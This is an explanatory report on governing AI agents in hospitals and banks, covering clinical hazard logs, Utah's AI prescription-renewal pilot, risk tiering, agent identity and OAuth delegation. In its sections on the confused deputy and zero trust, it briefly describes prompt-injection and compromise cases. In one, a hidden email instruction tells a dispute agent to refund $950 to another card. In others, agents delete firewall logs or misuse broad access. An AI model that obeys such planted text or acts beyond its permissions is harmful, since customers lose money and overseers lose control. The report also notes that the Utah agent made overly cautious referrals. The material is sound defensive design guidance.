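Two NHS standards on clinical risk apply to health software in England, including software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 covers makers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy the software. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and each requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management.

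Before the agent goes live, the hospital's safety officer writes a plan that defines the agent's task and the level of risk the hospital will accept. The officer gets the maker's safety documents, then works with doctors, pharmacists, IT staff and others who know the hospital's routines to examine how the agent will be used there. The maker cannot do this work because it does not know local details, such as a clinic that still sends its letters on paper.

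The team records each way the agent could harm a patient in a hazard log. For a renewal agent, one entry might be:

| Part of the entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent renews a blood thinner that a specialist has stopped |
| Cause | It can read pharmacy records but not the specialist's letter |
| Possible harm | Internal bleeding, which could be fatal |
| Initial risk | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 out of 5 |
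| Control | The pharmacy system refuses blood thinners without a doctor's approval |
| Evidence | Staff submit 50 test renewals, and the system refuses all of them |
| Remaining risk | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 out of 5 |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist |

The severity stays the same because a bleed would be just as dangerous with the control as without it. The control makes a bleed less likely, and the test gives the hospital evidence of that.

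The safety officer then writes a clinical safety case report, using the log and the test evidence to argue that the agent is safe enough to use in that hospital. The officer approves the report and senior management authorises the launch. The hospital has to keep the log up to date, so the team should review it after a new model version or a near miss.

This process requires a hospital to examine its own systems, which device approval doesn't do. Its weak point with agents is the likelihood rating. A team can estimate how often a printer fails from years of use, but it has no comparable record for a new agent. A rating of "very low" may therefore be little more than an opinion unless a control outside the model supports it.

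### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the device rules require an independent body to assess it. In most cases, this depends on the device's class under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires independent assessment. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other medical software is class I, which makers generally assess themselves.

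A renewal agent would be at least class IIa and therefore high-risk, and one that renews blood thinners could well be in a higher class. The summary agent reaches class IIa if its maker intends doctors to base treatment on it. A booking agent is normally outside both sets of rules. But the AI Act separately lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, so it would cover an agent that ranks emergency callers even if the agent were not a medical device.

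The May 2026 agreement that postponed the duties for credit scoring also moved the duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission had proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law. A hospital that buys a renewal agent now can rely on its device classification, but the resulting AI Act duties may still change.

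### Hospitals without a device approval to rely on

Most administrative agents, and many that draft text, will reach US hospitals without any review by the FDA. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published joint guidance for these hospitals in September 2025. They asked them to:

- set up a governance structure for AI, with named people responsible for it;
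- protect patients' privacy and tell them about the use of AI where appropriate;
- secure the data, and limit by contract what suppliers may do with it;
- monitor each tool's performance after launch;
- report safety events confidentially, so that other hospitals can learn from them;
- assess risks and bias, including whether the maker tested the tool on similar patients;
- train staff in what each tool can and cannot do.

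The guidance is voluntary and is not part of the accreditation standards. The two bodies planned to follow it with practical playbooks and a voluntary certification. Because the guidance is written for AI tools in general, it covers permissions and tool calls much less than the Financial Stability Board's practices do. A hospital could follow all seven points and still give its booking agent permission to cancel any appointment at the hospital.

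### Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than most places in letting an agent do a doctor's work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company Doctronic to use its AI to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. Its term was 12 months, with one possible extension of up to another 12. The service opened in January 2026.

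The state agreed not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the company for these renewals. It gave similar protection to doctors whose names appear on the renewals but who have no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies, so the agreement does not settle whether the FDA should regulate the agent. Doctronic's executives regard the agent as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

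#### What the agent does

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. The agent asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can approve a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

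The drug list initially had 192 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and asthma inhalers. It excluded controlled substances and injections but included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the irregular-heartbeat drug flecainide.

The agent must refer a case to a doctor if pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the patient's answers suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor before dispensing it.

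Doctors' review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The change from phase one to phase two matters most, because doctors can then find mistakes only after the agent has sent a renewal. The change also affects whether the agent counts as a medical device. While a doctor approves every renewal, the company can argue that the agent only supports a professional's decision, but it can no longer argue this once the agent sends renewals itself.

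The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. Utah later set minimum scores for Legion Health's narrower trial of psychiatric drug renewals. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports them as more than 98% agreement in the first phase and more than 99% in the second.

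#### Results so far

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the other 9%, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, doctors would want more information on about 65 of the 720 recommended renewals and consider about 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious.

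A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This second check could only raise the score, because it left out the renewals that the first doctor had approved. If the second doctors had also reviewed a sample of those, they might have found some that the first doctor should have questioned. Even 97% would fall short of the mark Utah set for Legion Health, if the state measured agreement in the same way.

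The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent about as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the agent and both doctors could agree and all be wrong. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

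The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, states that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months after launch. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its agent and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. A doctor had approved every renewal, so the safety record reflects the agent and the doctors working together. The numbers are also small. If 250 patients had no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

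The trial was still in phase one after seven months. Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement calls for a review of every renewal.

#### Objections and changes

The state's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started. In an April letter, eleven of the board's fourteen members called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who skip it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch. The reply defends phase one well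 but does little to justify the later phases, which were the board's main worry. The board formally adopted the letter in May, and the state has since set up a joint working group with it.

The state did make changes. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that pharmacy records do not reliably show laboratory results, new diagnoses or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. It considered requiring the agent to obtain the patient's full health record, or requiring a free video visit with a doctor. It decided only to have Doctronic recommend these steps and record why patients declined, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule could exclude them. Pharmacists in the state can already give emergency refills without seeing the full record.

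Officials reasoned that a full record would add little safety because the list already left out the drugs that depend most on recent tests. Their own memo weakens this argument. It cites metformin, which is on the list, as a drug for which kidney tests matter. It also proposes requiring current laboratory results before the agent renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, along with questions about bleeding and regular visits to a doctor. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It recommends removing flecainide, and the state later took one drug off the list.

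The memo also criticises Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the launch price of $4 a renewal (Medical Economics, 2026), the cap would nearly always have been $200. The office asked the company to delete the malpractice disclaimer and lift the cap for renewals, and the state has since reported changes to the terms that clarify liability.

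Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch. The only published study of Doctronic's technology at the time compared its diagnoses with those of doctors in 500 telehealth consultations, which is a different task from handling renewals. Michelle Mello of Stanford University warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs, and one of its founders has said the company can tune the agent to approve more renewals. State officials welcomed the agent's caution and said they were in no hurry to reduce it.

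## Defining an agent's task and classing its risk

The first design document for an agent sets out what it may do. The OCC's heading for this is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use", and the fictional bank could fill in the items for its dispute agent like this:

| Item | Entry for the dispute agent |
|---|---|
| What it is for | Settling complaints about card charges by refunding the valid ones |
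| What it must not do | Refuse a claim, refund more than the disputed charge, or pay any card except the one charged |
| Who or what may start it | The complaints system, when a customer files a dispute |
| Data it may use | The transaction, the complaint with its attachments, and the customer's earlier disputes |
| Systems it may use | Card records (read only), payments, case files and customer messages |
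| Actions it may take | Refund the charge, write a case note, and message the customer |
| When a person must review | The agent would refuse the claim or can't match it to a transaction |
| When staff must suspend it | It pays a wrong card, or pays out more than $30,000 in an hour, about three times the average |

Each entry should be specific enough for an engineer to enforce or a tester to try to break. An engineer can make the payment system reject any card except the one charged, but cannot turn "act in the customer's best interests" into a similar block. The prohibitions are necessary because the payment system can send money to any card, and describing the task as "settling complaints" does not rule that out.

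Writing the document also means the bank must settle questions that its clerks have so far decided case by case. Clerks refuse claims every day, but the bank does not let the agent do so, because a customer whose valid claim was refused may give up, and the bank would never learn of the mistake. An overpayment, by contrast, shows up in the accounts.

The entry on who may start the agent is easy to overlook. If any department can call the dispute agent, somebody will eventually use it for a task that nobody assessed. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. They run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions about clients, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

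### The inventory entry

An inventory lists every agent the organisation runs. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC suggests that the inventory link each agent's boundaries to its ownership, provenance, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements. For the dispute agent, the entry might list the head of card disputes as owner, the supplier and version of the model, the team that receives alerts, and the clerks who take over if the agent is off. The owner should have authority over refunds in order to decide how many of the agent's errors the bank will accept. A data scientist who built the agent can explain its errors but doesn't have that authority.

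An inventory compiled by asking departments which agents they use will miss any that nobody reports. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and issuing all identities and permissions from one central system. If that system also requires an inventory entry before it issues a login, an unlisted agent can't log in to the payment system unless someone shares an existing login with it.

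### The OCC's nine factors

With the task written down, the bank can assign the agent to a risk tier, a class based on the harm its failure could do, which sets how strict the controls are. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that a bank could consider under the OCC's framework:

- **Decision consequence:** what follows if the agent decides wrongly.
- **Reversibility:** whether the bank can undo the result.
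- **Customer and financial impact:** how many people a failure affects, and how much money.
- **Autonomy:** how far the agent goes without a person.
- **Data sensitivity:** how much harm a leak or misuse of the data would do.
- **Explainability:** whether staff can work out why the agent acted as it did.
- **Provenance:** where the model, software and data came from.
- **Permission scope:** what the agent has the technical right to do.
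- **Interdependencies:** which other systems rely on the agent, and which ones it relies on.

The glosses are a plain reading of the OCC's short labels.

### What autonomy scales measure

Autonomy is hard to score because published scales define it differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off, and an observer can only watch the agent or switch it off.

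By design, the scale leaves out what the agent has the power to do. Feng and colleagues' example is an agent that runs unsupervised in the background but can use only a calculator. It has high autonomy but could do little damage.

IMDA measures that power separately, as the agent's "action-space", which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. It judges autonomy by the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement. An agent that follows a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement. IMDA's guide is voluntary and covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that these organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

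*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a third scale, based on whether the agent can cause a consequential effect. At level A1 the agent can only analyse and propose, at A2 it acts after approval, at A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents.

Suppose the bank considers two versions of its dispute agent. One drafts refunds for clerks to send, and the other pays them itself. Both pass doubtful claims to staff. The scales would probably place them as follows:

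| Scale | Drafts refunds | Pays refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5: user as approver | Level 4 of 5: user as approver |
| IMDA's levels of human involvement | First of 4: agent proposes, human operates | Third of 4: agent operates, human approves |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | A1: proposes | A3: acts alone within limits |

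Feng and colleagues' scale puts both versions at the same level, because each agent plans its own work and consults a person only when it needs approval or runs into a problem. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a card dispute is the customer. The bank therefore has to treat its clerks as the user before the scale can measure its oversight.

Other scales differ even more. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale whose lowest level is a system that can conduct "a single automated task". An agent that only settles disputes might belong at that level, even if it pays the refunds itself. Listing an agent as "autonomy level 4" in an inventory is therefore of little use unless the entry also names the scale and lists the agent's permissions.

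### Classing the dispute agent twice

The OCC does not expect banks to use its framework to assess themselves, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported. The fictional bank sets up its own low, medium and high tiers. It scores each of the nine factors from 1 to 3, based on the worst failure it can reasonably foresee.

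| Factor | Drafts | Pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision consequence | 1 | 2 | A clerk can correct a draft, but a wrong refund reaches a customer |
| Reversibility | 1 | 3 | Staff can delete a draft, but the bank may never recover a payment |
| Customer and financial impact | 1 | 2 | The paying agent sends out $230,000 a day |
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | Nobody approves the paying agent's refunds |
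| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | Both versions read customers' transactions and emails |
| Explainability | 2 | 2 | Logs show what either version read, but not fully why it decided |
| Provenance | 2 | 2 | An outside company supplies the model and may change it |
| Permission scope | 1 | 2 | Only the paying agent can use the payment system |
| Interdependencies | 1 | 2 | A payment also changes balances and the bank's ledgers |
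| **Average** | **1.33** | **2.22** | |
| **Highest score** | **2** | **3** | |

If the bank classes each agent by its average score, with cut-offs at 1.5 and 2.5, the drafting agent is low-risk and the paying agent is medium-risk. If it uses the highest score instead, the drafting agent is medium-risk and the paying agent is high-risk.

The drafting agent's low scores depend on clerks actually examining 2,000 drafts a day. When Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, classed the work of an agent that handles its internal IT requests, it asked how severe a mistake would be, whether the company could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. If clerks can't realistically review each draft, the bank should score the drafting agent much as it scores the paying one.

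### Why the worst factor should set the tier

In an average, low scores on some factors offset high scores on others. Suppose the supplier documents its model thoroughly and the bank improves its logs, so that the scores for provenance and explainability both fall to 1. The paying agent's average drops from 2.22 to 2.00, but money sent to the wrong card is no easier to get back.

The problem gets worse as the questionnaire gets longer. If an agent scores 3 on one factor and 1 on all the others, its average over *n* factors is 1 + 2/*n*. With nine factors that is 1.22, and with twelve it is 1.17. With more than four factors, the average is below 1.5, so an agent that can take an irreversible action but is otherwise harmless stays in the low tier.

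*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) avoids this by scoring agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and letting the highest score set the tier. Its typical decision-support system, the kind a doctor might consult, averages only 1.42 but is classed as high-risk because some of these systems work with regulated data. The framework also calculates an average, which is meant to separate low from medium risk, but this never changes the result. An agent that averages 1.5 or more must have scored at least 2 on some dimension, which already takes it out of the low tier.

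The weakness of their approach is that it can class nearly everything as high-risk. Their rubric gives a score of 3 to any agent that uses regulated data, which could be most agents in a bank or hospital. Both versions of the dispute agent would probably fall in the top tier, where the recommended controls include third-party validation and possibly board approval. If a board has to approve every drafting tool, it will have less time to review an agent that moves money.

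Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the method is too restrictive, and mention that the NHS introduced note-taking software despite its high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that strict classing will lead to better innovation in the long run. The first point is sound, but they offer no data for the claim about innovation.

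A bank can keep the rule and still distinguish its agents by risk if it limits which factors can put an agent in the top tier on their own. Reversibility, decision consequence, and customer and financial impact are the strongest candidates because they describe the harm itself. A 3 for data sensitivity could instead trigger strict data controls, whatever the agent's tier. The dispute agent's classes would stay the same, since a 3 for reversibility is enough to make the paying agent high-risk.

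No rule can correct an inaccurate score. In their illustrative table, Liu and colleagues give agents that execute payments and purchases a 1 for action authority, although their rubric reserves 3 for "full transaction execution authority". With a 3, these agents would be high-risk instead of medium. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and an owner who wants to launch by Christmas has a reason to score the risk too low. The bank should have someone outside the refunds department score the agent separately, then discuss with the owner any factor on which their scores differ.

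Dayos classed the risk of each type of request instead of the whole agent. Its agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The bank could similarly class refunds by size. Splitting the work between two cooperating agents would not lower the risk tier under Liu and colleagues' rules, because a system of several agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it.

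The tier then determines how much scrutiny a proposal gets. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Proposals at the lower levels go through a light process, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and the higher ones go to enterprise architects, who review how the agent fits with the company's other systems.

### When to class an agent again

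A classification applies to one agent doing one task with one set of permissions. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may repeat the assessment after a material change. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or working environment could invalidate a certificate, but renewal would be faster for minor updates. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance which changes trigger a review.

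For the dispute agent, the triggers could include:

- **Task:** The bank wants the agent to refuse claims as well as grant them. This adds a kind of harm that the first assessment left out, so the bank should score all nine factors again.
- **Permissions:** The drafting agent gains access to the payment system. Its tier rises from medium to high even if not a word of its instructions changes.
- **Model:** The supplier releases a new version. The tier may well stay the same, because the agent can still do only what its permissions allow, but the bank needs to look again at explainability and provenance and repeat its tests.

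Changing the agent's instructions from "refund if the customer cancelled before the charge" to "refund if the claim seems fair" requires a new classification, because it gives the agent far more to decide. Correcting a spelling mistake in the message to customers is also an edit to a text file, but it needs no new classification.

Changes outside an agent can raise its risk, and its owner may not hear of them. If the payments department starts sending refunds instantly, staff lose the few hours in which they could have cancelled a wrong one. If the number of disputes doubles, an hour of misdirected refunds costs about $19,000 instead of $9,600. If the inventory records which systems each agent depends on, whoever changes the payment system can see which owners to tell.

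Small changes can also add up to a large one. The bank might let the agent read a second year of disputes in March, accept claims from business customers in June and issue goodwill credits in September, each time judging the change too minor for a review. A yearly review should therefore compare the agent with the permitted-use document that the bank approved at launch, as well as with the latest version.

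## Mapping the systems an agent touches and granting its permissions

The dispute agent's permitted-use document lists four systems: card records, payments, case files and customer messages. Each connects to other systems, and the bank needs to know which ones before it grants access. Large organisations usually keep this information in an enterprise architecture, which is a map of their processes, the applications that support each process, the data in each application and the people who own them. Enterprise architects maintain the map and review proposed changes against it.

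An architect can start from card disputes on the map and find which applications that work depends on. They can also trace back from the payment system to find everything that sends it instructions, and so whom to warn before changing it.

### What an architecture review asks

Reviewers ask mostly the same questions about any new system that writes to an existing one. Some of the answers change when the new system is an agent, because nobody decides in advance which steps it will take.

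| Question | A fixed refund program | The dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it use, and in what order? | The design shows one path | The design shows six tools, usable in any order |
| What data can it change? | The fields named in its code | Anything its permissions allow |
| How many changes will it make? | One refund for each approved claim | Unknown until it runs, so the bank sets a maximum |
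| What if it stops halfway? | It resumes at the last completed step | It may plan again and repeat a refund, so the target must refuse duplicates |
| Whose input does it rely on? | Fields from the bank's own systems | Also text written by customers and merchants |
| What counts as a change to it? | New code | New code, new instructions or a new model from the supplier |

Reviewers can't examine every path an agent might take. An agent with six tools can make six calls in 6⁶, or 46,656, possible sequences, before counting the amounts and account numbers it could put into each call. Reviewers can instead assume that the agent may call any tool at any time, with any input the tool accepts, and ask what the worst result would be.

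The dispute agent could do the most harm through the payment system, which can send any amount to any card. The fictional bank therefore adds a refund ledger between the agent and the payment system. The agent writes a case number and an amount in the ledger, and the payment system takes the card number from the original transaction. The agent no longer needs access to the payment system, but it stays in the high-risk tier because the bank may still be unable to recover a mistaken refund.

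The Financial Stability Board also suggests that firms document which systems connect to the internet and whether those connections are necessary, and separate the most valuable systems from the rest of the network.

A system map goes out of date whenever somebody connects two systems without telling the architects. Agents make this more likely because staff can often connect one to a new tool in minutes. Organisations also have no settled way to show agents on the map. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask how an organisation might identify agents in its enterprise architecture and whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or change with each task.

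### An identity of its own

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing login. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described it as common for people to give agents their own personal and work credentials. If the dispute agent used a clerk's login, it would have all the clerk's permissions, and the bank could no longer prove who made a given refund. NIST considers this especially serious for financial transactions and health information, where organisations need that proof.

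A shared service account, a login that several programs use, causes a similar problem. The log shows that one of the programs made the payment but not which one. The account also accumulates every permission any of the programs has ever needed, and staff can't shut out one program without shutting out the others.

Like IMDA, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a separate identity for each agent. It adds that each identity should have its own cryptographic keys, and that organisations should regularly compare their registry of identities with the agents actually running. This comparison can reveal agents that somebody started without approval, as well as entries for agents that no longer run but whose keys a thief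 could still use.

An agent's security also depends on the kind of credential it uses. Many developers give agents an API key, a fixed string of characters that grants access to a service. The key doesn't prove who is using it and usually gives access to everything the service offers. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Safer methods include SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software, and proof of possession, which makes a stolen token useless without the matching private key.

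An identity shows only who is making a request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential might allow access to a system but doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

### How an agent acts on someone's behalf

When the dispute agent reads a customer's transactions, it does so because she asked the bank to look into one of them. A widely used family of standards called OAuth can record that relationship in a token, a digital pass that states who may do what. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how one program can trade tokens for a new one that suits the next system. For the $60 streaming dispute, the exchange could work like this:

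1. The customer signs in to the bank's app and files the dispute. The sign-in system issues a token that identifies her, called the subject token.
2. The software around the model proves the agent's identity with the agent's own key and receives a second token, called the actor token.
3. That software sends both tokens to the bank's authorisation server. It asks for access to one target, the card system, for one purpose, reading transactions.
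4. The server checks both tokens and the bank's policy. It then issues a new token that names the customer and the agent, works only at the card system and expires after ten minutes.
5. The software presents the new token to the card system, which returns the transaction and logs that the dispute agent read it for this customer.

The model never needs to see a token, so hidden text in an email can't trick it into revealing one.

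Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity while acting for someone else. Their standard also permits impersonation, in which the card system can't tell the agent from the customer. A bank that wants usable records should choose delegation and configure it deliberately, because the standard doesn't require the authorisation server to name both parties in the token.

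Under the standard, a token covers every requested right at every requested target, which can leave an agent with more access than the bank intended. If the software makes a single request for read and write access to both the card system and the case files, the agent can write to card records even if it only needed to read them. Making a separate request for each system avoids this.

The other is that the exchange creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one. If the customer withdraws her complaint after two minutes and the bank cancels her token, the agent's token may keep working for another eight minutes. A short expiry time limits the damage, and the card system can also check whether the case is still open.

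A customer can delegate to the agent only the rights she has. She can read her own transactions, but she can't issue herself a refund, so she can't delegate the right to issue one. The bank itself has to give the agent permission to write to the refund ledger, and it needs other ways to tie each refund to a genuine case.

The standard is also incomplete for chains of agents. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, note that a token can list earlier actors but that no shared rules exist for preserving and checking the list as it passes between systems. Their draft proposes such rules. In another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds that existing standards don't represent delegated actors consistently. Until the industry agrees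 on shared rules, a bank that passes work between agents from different suppliers will probably have to write its own.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is given authority for one purpose and misuses it at someone else's direction. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a folder containing billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

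The hidden instruction in the streaming dispute, to refund $950 to a different card, would exploit the agent in the same way. The attacker has no access to the bank's money and must get the agent to use its access instead.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

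In another of its examples, someone outside the IT department asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. With delegation, the server could check whether the person making the request was allowed to delete logs, and refuse. Delegation would also help if a customer asked the bank's dispute agent to look up her neighbour's transactions.

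The bank relies on the ledger to limit refunds. The ledger accepts an entry only for an open case and only up to the disputed charge, and the agent cannot specify a card. An instruction to send $950 elsewhere would fail because of both the amount and the destination. The cap on the amount would also stop the misplaced decimal point that turned $2,500 into $250,000.

### Least privilege for one case at a time

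Least privilege is hard to apply to staff. A clerk may need to open any customer's account during the day, so banks tend to give clerks access to all of them. An agent's software can request a new access token for each case in a fraction of a second, so the bank can grant the agent access to one account for one dispute and withdraw it afterwards.

The Financial Stability Board recommends dynamic access management for agents, in which software grants, changes or removes permissions according to circumstances. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry specific conditions. For example, a token could limit the agent to reading the transactions on one account, rather than granting the general "read transactions" permission that an ordinary token might carry.

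Limiting the agent to accounts with open disputes greatly reduces the bank's exposure. Suppose 2,000 disputes are spread over a day and each stays open for ten minutes on average. About 14 are then open at any moment (2,000 × 10 / 1,440 minutes), so an attacker who took control of the agent could read about 14 customers' accounts at once, instead of every account at the bank. Over a whole day the attacker could still reach 2,000, so the bank also has to notice the attack. The limit works only if the agent can't open or reopen cases itself.

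The same principle applies when an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent. If the dispute agent uses a sub-agent to read an attachment, the sub-agent needs access only to that attachment. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against letting agents delegate work without approval unless each grant has an expiry time and the organisation records who passed what to whom. Without these controls, a sub-agent could be allowed to issue refunds merely because the agent that created it was.

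Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable" at deployment. The bank can base permissions on the permitted-use document instead of predicting what the agent will do. When the agent needs something the document doesn't permit, it passes the case to a clerk. Less of the work is automated this way, but the bank will be able to see from the clerks' records which missing permissions come up often enough to reconsider.

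#### How common excess permissions are

There is some evidence that agents often have too much access, but neither NIST nor the Australian Signals Directorate shows what share of agents at banks or hospitals have more permissions than they need. NIST based its August account on public comments and extensive contact with companies that build and use agents. It describes shared credentials and long-lived keys as familiar practice and broad role-based access as a continuing problem, but gives no figures. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the risk with hypothetical cases.

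An organisation can measure this for its own agents by comparing the permissions it has granted them with those they use. If the dispute agent ran on an old service account with 40 permissions and used 6 of them in a month of testing, the other 34 would be candidates for removal. Some of those might cover rare events, such as an airline collapse, so the owner should check each one before removing it. The comparison misses permissions that the agent uses but shouldn't have, so the owner also needs to check the six it used against the permitted-use document.

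Tight permissions may not be enough to limit an agent's access. NIST warns that an agent can gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or by finding and using a forgotten credential. Before launching an agent, a bank therefore also has to remove old keys and passwords from the systems the agent can read.

### Zero trust

Many company networks still check users when they enter, then let them reach most of the systems inside. NIST set out an alternative, zero trust architecture, in Special Publication 800-207 in 2020. Under zero trust, being inside the network does not by itself give a person or program access to anything. Each time one of them requests a resource, a policy decision point evaluates the requester's identity, the condition of the requesting device or software, and the circumstances. A policy enforcement point in front of the resource then allows or blocks the connection.

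The main benefit for an agent is that permission lasts only as long as the reason for it. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation checks a customer-support agent's access only at start-up. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent keeps using its old approvals to reach functions that should require a new check each time. Because the organisation hasn't separated its agents, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

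Checking each of the dispute agent's calls would mean about 12,000 decisions a day, or one every seven seconds on average, which modern software can handle easily. The bigger drawback is that the agent has to stop if the decision service fails.

Zero trust doesn't establish that a permitted action is sensible. The decision point will let an agent with a valid token and an open case refund a charge that the customer really did make. Rules for single actions, such as a maximum amount, are a separate layer. NIST also notes that zero trust projects are increasingly common, but many organisations have yet to limit access to the moment it is needed.

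### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's project on agents is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published the concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. In the paper, the center asks about identification, authentication, authorisation, audit and prompt injection, and lists existing standards that might help, including OAuth, SPIFFE and zero trust. It hopes eventually to publish a practice guide based on systems built in its laboratory.

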